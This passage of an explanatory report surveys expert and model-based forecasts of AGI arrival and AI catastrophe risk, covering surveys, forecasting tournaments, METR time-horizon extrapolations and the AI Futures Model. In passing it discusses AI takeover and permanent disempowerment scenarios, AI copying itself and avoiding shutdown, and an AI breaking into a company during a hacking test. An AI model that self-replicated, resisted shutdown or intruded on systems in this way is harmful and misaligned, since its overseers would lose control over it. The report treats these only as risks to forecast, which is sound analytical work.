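These dates are probably so much earlier than the panel's mainly because of who answered. People who expect AGI in 2080 have less reason to devote their careers to its dangers, and the organisers are unlikely to invite them. One critic said the guests came mainly from a cluster of like-minded groups, and the organisers agreed that an event about existential risk selects for certain views. The wording can't explain the gap. The summit's definition allows a tenth of all roles to remain beyond AI, but it includes most physical jobs, which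 should make it harder to meet than the panel's in that respect.

The guests could still be right despite this selection. They have thought about the question far more than the typical conference author and may have noticed early how fast AI was improving. But they read one another's work, so their 59 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 59 independent ones would be.

Heads of AI companies have given even earlier dates. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Both men see their companies' models before the public does, but they also raise money from investors who hope these predictions are right.

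### Opinions since the summer of 2026

The AI Impacts respondents answered in October 2023, the safety leaders in February 2026 and the panel in April and May 2026. They all answered before AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

The panel's next two waves covered other subjects. Wave 9 was about catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy, as the institute reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Wave 10 was about health, wealth and happiness, the subject of *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

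The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, published at the start of September, found that most of the national security specialists surveyed expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. The institute chose them for their knowledge of security, so their answers are better evidence of how far belief in short timelines has spread among officials than of when AGI will arrive.

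*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys asked different questions, and wanting to slow development doesn't show when someone expects human-level AI, but the comparison is consistent with a growing sense of urgency.

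Researchers' forecast dates for human-level AI shifted by thirteen years in little more than a year, around the release of ChatGPT. The events of autumn 2026 could easily have shifted them again, so even the panel's answers from May might be a poor guide to what the same experts would say in December.

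## How likely experts think an AI catastrophe is

Experts disagree about the risk from AI even more than about when human-level AI will arrive. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In the main surveys, the medians for this century or the long run range from 0.38% to 25%. That spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from the surveys asking about different outcomes.

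### What counts as a catastrophe

Extinction is the narrowest outcome that these surveys and forecasts cover. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as fewer than 5,000 people surviving in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI Impacts asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, gave human extinction as an example, and let respondents decide what else counted. Other questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked tournament participants and its expert panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, or over 800 million today, within a five-year period.

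An estimate for a catastrophe that meets the 10% threshold can't be converted into an estimate for an existential catastrophe, or the reverse, because either can happen without the other. A virus that killed a billion people would meet the threshold, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if the survivors were able to rebuild. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed too few people to meet the threshold.

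| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts 2023 | "extremely bad", such as extinction | long run, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% |
| AI experts, tournament 2022 | extinction | by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, tournament 2022 | extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, tournament 2022 | over 10% of people die | by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, tournament 2022 | over 10% of people die | by 2100 | 2.13% |
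| Expert panel, 2026 | over 10% of people die | by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | by 2100 | 25% |

Estimates are much higher for less severe events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public said 35%. Superforecasters therefore think AI is likely to cause harm on this smaller scale, but doubt that the harm would amount to a global catastrophe.

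In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study, explains that financial losses above $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to the other surveys. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, and five years of AI-driven fraud on that scale would qualify even if nobody died.

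Some surveys don't report a probability. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of the national security specialists surveyed thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This result can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because one person's limit might be 1% and another's 30%.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

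AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes. The mean is higher because a minority gave large numbers. Of all respondents, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

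Most of the AI researchers surveyed (68%) still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Overall, most respondents saw at least a 5% chance of disaster.

Each researcher also answered one of three more direct questions. Of those asked about AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 47% gave it at least a 10% chance. The share was 41% when the question covered only the next 100 years, and 51% when it covered only cases in which people couldn't control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so that question should have produced lower estimates than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so the four-point gap could be chance, or naming a cause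 may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers also came to expect high-level machine intelligence thirteen years sooner over that year, but they did not, on the whole, consider it more dangerous.

### Slow and rapid progress

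In Wave 9 of its panel survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people, depending on how far AI had progressed by 2030. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

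Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve for 2030 and by five for the later dates. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But the two scenarios also differ in how powerful AI is by 2030. In the slow scenario it is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. AI that powerful might be just as dangerous if it had taken a century to build.

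To isolate the effect of speed, the institute would have to compare two worlds in which AI reached the same level at different times, such as 2030 and 2060. The experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 is still only a fifth as high in the slow world as in the fast one. If they thought that only AI's level mattered, and expected the slow world to reach the same level well before 2100, its risk should have largely caught up by then. They must therefore expect either that the extra time would make AI safer or that slow progress might not produce such powerful AI this century, but the medians don't show which.

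The survey is good evidence that experts associate rapid progress with danger, but it doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. People in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, but sending the patients home wouldn't save them. Similarly, an expert who imagines rapid progress may also imagine companies racing one another and governments failing to regulate them, which would be dangerous in themselves.

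A count of deaths also leaves out some of the harm that experts expect. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that by 2040 at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian. That shift might not be permanent, but if it were, it could be part of an existential catastrophe that the 10% threshold wouldn't capture.

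### The persuasion tournament

The 2022 tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. For about four months, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for long-run questions it rewarded participants who accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

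The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill more than 10% of people by 2100. But Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. A fairly low estimate can still justify more spending if people think a problem is neglected.

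Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that no result would embarrass them for decades. Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex topics, and another recalled waiting so long for feedback that they had forgotten their own reasoning.

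The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They held discussions over eight weeks, in writing and by video call, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

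Both groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even this was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations than to theory. The security incidents of 2026 are therefore the right kind of evidence for them, though breaking into a company during a hacking test falls well short of surviving an attempted shutdown.

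The groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including very low well-being and major falls in population. The worried group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

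The tournament shows a similar pattern. Among participants who answered a later survey, the AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts put the chance at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the estimates were 7% and 3%, so the experts' was only a little over twice as high. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could become powerful enough to threaten everyone, and whether people would have dealt with the danger by then.

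### Who answers the surveys

The 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave the highest estimates. Their median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, their mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Much of this risk may be disempowerment rather than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% and added that disempowerment wouldn't necessarily make the future bad. Selection effects probably make this group's AGI dates earlier, and they are likely to raise its risk estimates too.

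Selection probably affected the tournament too. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 2026 panel's experts answered almost the same question, on the deaths of more than 10% of people. Even assuming rapid progress, their median for 2100 was 10%, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. The panel is much larger and draws on a wider range of professions, so its figures better reflect what experts in general think.

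This doesn't show that the worried experts are wrong. People may join safety groups because they have studied the arguments and found them convincing. Superforecasters are also a selected group, and their record comes mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and their views on long-run risk.

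How the question is asked can also change the answers. In a related study of the public, college graduates gave much lower estimates of existential risk from AI when they first saw examples of very unlikely events expressed as odds. The estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has shown how much less.

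### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is central to the case for catastrophe. Experts who knew less about such ideas tended to be less worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it.

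Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They knew the terms and were worried about the risk, so this group alone may have produced part of the correlation.

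Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds. Each participant read a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 project spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their minds either. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why a typical AI researcher isn't worried, but it can't explain the views of sceptics who know them well.

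In the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This may be because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried spend more time thinking about it.

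### Different base rates

The sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 project started from different base rates, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, who drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. Both are reasonable uses of history, but they lead to starting estimates so far apart that later evidence is unlikely to bring them together.

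The worried group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. One commenter on the results suggested that the two positions, rather than temperament, may explain this. A sceptic can simply say that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain, in several steps, how it would come about. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

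General attitudes to danger also seem to affect the forecasts. Tournament participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats too. Disagreement about how AI works would do little to explain this pattern on its own.

### Risk from human-machine fusion

None of these surveys included a question about how likely human-machine fusion is to cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved, including deepfakes, engineered viruses and AI-assisted dictatorship, but none involved joining people with machines. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence also covers only "unaided machines".

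The existing questions don't make clear how to count people who have merged with machines. If everyone had gradually replaced their brain with artificial parts by 2100, one forecaster might call it extinction because fewer than 5,000 biological humans were left, while another might see no catastrophe. The AI safety leaders faced a similar problem with the word "disempowerment", which one of them wouldn't apply to a future in which people deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of their values.

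## What trends and models forecast

Surveys record what people expect, while other forecasts fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. World population is one of the longest series used this way, and it followed its curve for centuries before diverging from it.

### Population and world output

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly 2,000 years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. The curve is close to a simple hyperbola,

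$$N(t) = \frac{C}{T-t},$$

where $T$ is the date of infinity and $C$ is about 180 billion. Dividing 180 billion by the number of years left gives 2.7 billion people for 1960 and 4.9 billion for 1990. The true figures were about 3.0 and 5.3 billion. On such a curve, each doubling uses up half of the time that remains. Population should therefore have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

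About 8.3 billion people were alive when the day predicted for infinite population passed, based on the October figure in TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The growth rate refutes the prediction's curve, because it should have kept climbing but peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The missed date alone would not refute the curve, because the prediction had a margin of error.

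Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained why population might have followed such a curve for so long. Each person has some chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology $A$ improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, $p$. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, so population grew in step with it:

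$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = gp, \qquad \frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p.$$

Here $g$ is the research productivity of one person, and $\alpha$ measures how much extra workers add to the output of a fixed amount of land. In this model, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, which roughly fits the data. Population was growing by 0.0045% a year in 10,000 BC, when there were four million people, by 0.056% in AD 1, when there were 170 million, and by 2% in 1960, when there were three billion. Kremer also found that among regions isolated from one another, those that began with more people had faster technological change.

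The pattern ended when people became richer and chose to have fewer children. Kremer's fuller model allows for this, but von Foerster's curve doesn't. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population followed a hyperbola from 1700 to 2000 that would have reached infinity in 2030, then fell below that curve. He fits a new curve that peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion. TechSpot's figure is already above that peak, although Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly lower than the United Nations' numbers. His curve describes the slowdown well, but like von Foerster's, it predicts dates by extending a curve fitted to past data.

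World output has kept closer to its old path. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to estimates of output since 10,000 BC and included random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift the later course of history. In simulations that start in 10,000 BC, output reaches infinity at very different times, with a median of 1527. In those that start from the actual output of 2019, the median is 2047, give or take 16 years. On that path, output would reach $500 trillion in 2037, which requires average growth of about 11% a year from 2019.

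Output since 1990 has grown more slowly and steadily than the model in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) predicts from earlier history. Roodman describes the conventional view as being that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. But he shows that standard economic models produce steady growth only if economists assume that something, such as population, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, growth tends to accelerate or collapse. He reads his result as a sign that the economy is less stable than it looks, rather than a forecast of a particular date.

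*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses the loop that Kremer described to explain why growth has recently been steady. Ideas get harder to find, so growth accelerates only if more output leads to more people, who then find more ideas. That link failed when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI could replace it, because a richer economy can buy more chips and run more AI researchers whatever happens to birth rates. The long-run record is some evidence that such a loop can accelerate growth for a very long time, but it gives no useful date for when AI might do so.

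### Earlier forecasts from computing power

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 20 million billion calculations a second. He extended his price curve to forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023, and the computing power of all human brains together in 2049. These dates are for the hardware only, and the method doesn't estimate when anyone will know what program to run on it.

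Cotra tried to close that gap in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. She asked how much computation developers would need to *train* a sufficiently capable system, and compared this with several biological quantities. The smallest was the computation one brain does while growing up, and the largest was all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. She put the probability of "transformative AI", defined as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year, at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

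Such a forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose the system needs $10^{34}$ operations and the largest training run so far used $3 \times 10^{23}$, about as many as GPT-3's. If effective compute triples every year, closing the gap takes 22 years. If it grows tenfold a year, roughly the recent rate, closing the gap takes less than 11.

### Current trends in AI

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a score of 174 reached in November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which Epoch AI had put at about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, scores would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to only about 168, so Fable 5.2 arrived five or six months ahead of the trend.

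Nobody knows what score corresponds to an AI that can replace a researcher. Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Forecasts that extend the past growth rate of training compute probably predict too much growth, unless chip production speeds up. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. But Bogaart and colleagues report that the new AI computing capacity installed each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, if companies give each training run a larger share of their chips or more time, but it can't do so indefinitely.

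### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the trend that forecasters use most for automated coding. If the horizon is now $H_0$, the goal is $H^*$ and the doubling time is $d$, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right).$$

In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of about three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching a one-year horizon would take about 9.4 doublings. METR first estimated the doubling time at seven months, based on models from 2019 to early 2025. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, later used 5.5 months, and its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, shortened his estimate to four months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

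| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2028 | January 2029 | September 2029 |
| One working year | June 2029 | August 2030 | October 2031 |
| Three working years | January 2030 | May 2031 | October 2032 |

The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the required horizon. Raising the required horizon from one year to three delays the date by six months to a year, while lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date for a one-year horizon by more than two years.

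The table also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working year in June 2028, twelve months earlier than in the table, and infinity in September 2029. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time however long the task would take a person. A measured horizon of three hours is too short to show whether the doubling time will stay constant or shrink, and forecasters disagree strongly about it.

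### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project became well known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It has since replaced the models behind that scenario with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress many times with different assumptions.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains with four times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold.

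The model then needs an estimate of how much effective compute is enough for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the project based this estimate only on the time horizon. Kokotajlo initially thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that there may be no right finite horizon, and add two other ways to set the requirement.

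Their favourite is coding speedup, or "uplift". An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19:

$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

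which gives May 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 4 in April, while METR's experiment suggested 1.04 to 1.2 and probably underestimated it. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029.

The third method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies, which should reflect how much useful work customers get from the models. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion by early 2026. Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all three methods extrapolate the same burst of progress in coding agents and would probably all fail if it slowed.

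The model's takeoff stage begins once the automated coder arrives. Automated coding lets a company run more experiments, and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) improves as effective compute grows. Better research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute again. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, followed by AI that matches or beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project treats as AGI.

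In August, Eli Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasting model so that a company must train a new AI model before it can benefit from a software improvement. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument about generation times implies. The forecasting model still leaves out AI's effects on chip research and on the wider economy, so Lifland expects a faster takeoff than it predicts.

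### The forecasts from 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then sharply earlier. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history up to January 2026. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2070, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
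|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In early 2026, newspapers exaggerated the delay because they confused the most likely year, which the scenario's title referred to, with the median, which the later dates referred to. A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, but still have a median of 2031 because the smaller chances in later years add up. Comparing the old most likely year with the new median would then show a delay even if the forecaster hadn't changed their mind.

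The jump in November came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate from it that AI is already making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

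After the model failed, the forecasters got new dates from it by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May. They checked these dates against simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own speedup gave mid-2028.

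Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their model had been wrong, which is a good reason to trust its new output less than its old. The filtered runs are the few that happened to match one estimate. METR said it would not have been surprised if the overall pace had increased by a factor of only 1.3. In that case, AI would account for a speedup of about 1.2 times, and there would be almost no reason to change the model. Most of the simpler methods also use Anthropic's data, so they aren't independent checks. If the acceleration came partly from a one-time improvement, as nostalgebraist suspects, all of these dates are too early.

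Mowshowitz thinks the change was in the right direction but too large. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that forecasters should have reacted months earlier to what the companies were already reporting.

Even a correct model could not give a precise date. Li and colleagues prove that in their random model of self-improvement, uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. A forecaster who can only place the explosion between one and four years away will later only be able to place it between one and four months away. The date also depends on how "doubling every 4.5 months" is interpreted. With the same returns to research, their explosion comes after 16.7 months if the phrase describes the initial speed,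 and after 19 months if it describes the first complete doubling.

### Slower forecasts

Economists usually forecast output rather than AI ability. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research, and they calibrate it to the history of US automation. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. The gains are small because tasks that machines still can't do, which they call weak links, limit total output, much like Thorstad's bottlenecks.

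Jones and Tonetti's result is compatible with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. AI could do all the research at an AI company while the need for builders, nurses and regulators held economic growth to 3%. The two forecasts conflict over what happens next. Jones and Tonetti assume that automation will spread much as it has before, while the AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to remove the remaining weak links quickly. Past automation, in which each machine could do only a few tasks, is a reasonable guide to the next several years, but a poor one if AI learns to do nearly all tasks at once.

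Researchers who expect bottlenecks within AI development, such as Naam, Garicano and Imas, mostly dispute the takeoff stage. They accept that progress is fast but doubt that it will lead to runaway acceleration, so they think an automated coder could arrive on the project's schedule without the later stages following within a year. None of them gives a date to compare with 2027, which makes their position harder to test.

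### Why models and surveys differ by decades

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI around 2050. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

The gap comes partly from definitions and partly from timing. A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research. It doesn't have to be able to repair a roof, as the machines in the 2023 survey would, or meet most of a panel's idea of AGI. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's study, and between August and November Kokotajlo moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from around the end of 2028 to 2027.

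The project also assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel's forecasts have to allow for regulation, war and falling investment. Suppose there is a 40% chance that something holds AI back for most of the century. The overall probability then reaches 50% only when the forecast without a slowdown reaches 83% (0.5/0.6). In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, so his median would move to about mid-2029. Lifland's median would move much further, from 2030 to about 2050, because his 90% date was October 2070. This estimate for Lifland assumes that his uncertainty has a typical skewed shape (a lognormal curve).

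In spring 2026, Lifland's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at cognitive work was about 2033, while the panel gave even odds of AI meeting a somewhat easier standard by the late 2050s. The forecasts were made at about the same time and use similar definitions, which largely rules out those factors as explanations for the gap. Possible slowdowns could account for much of it. The rest is a disagreement about whether the trends of the past two years will continue, and most of the panel's experts have not published a model that shows where they expect those trends to change.

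## How accurate past forecasts have been

Both optimists and sceptics made forecasts about 2025 and 2026 that people can now check. Most underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of ability. Their record on AI's wider effects is mixed, and nobody can yet grade their forecasts of AGI or catastrophe.

### How to grade a probability

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance isn't simply wrong if it happens. Graders therefore score many forecasts together, often with the Brier score, which is the average of

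$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters have no reason to shade their answers, because someone who believes the chance is 30% minimises the expected penalty by answering 30%.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores, which square the gap between forecast and outcome, are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen.

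Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of misjudgment than one. The superforecasters had also given probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models reached on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading). If the four results were unrelated, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. They were related, because better language models raised all the scores together. But however closely they were related, the chance of all four could be no higher than 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. Either way, the superforecasters probably misjudged AI. For the experts, the same calculation gives a chance between 0.2% and 8.6%, which is much weaker evidence of a mistake.

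### Expert forecasts of AI's abilities

The tournament's participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated carbon removal. They expected machines to be removing 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions graded so far, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than the program's.

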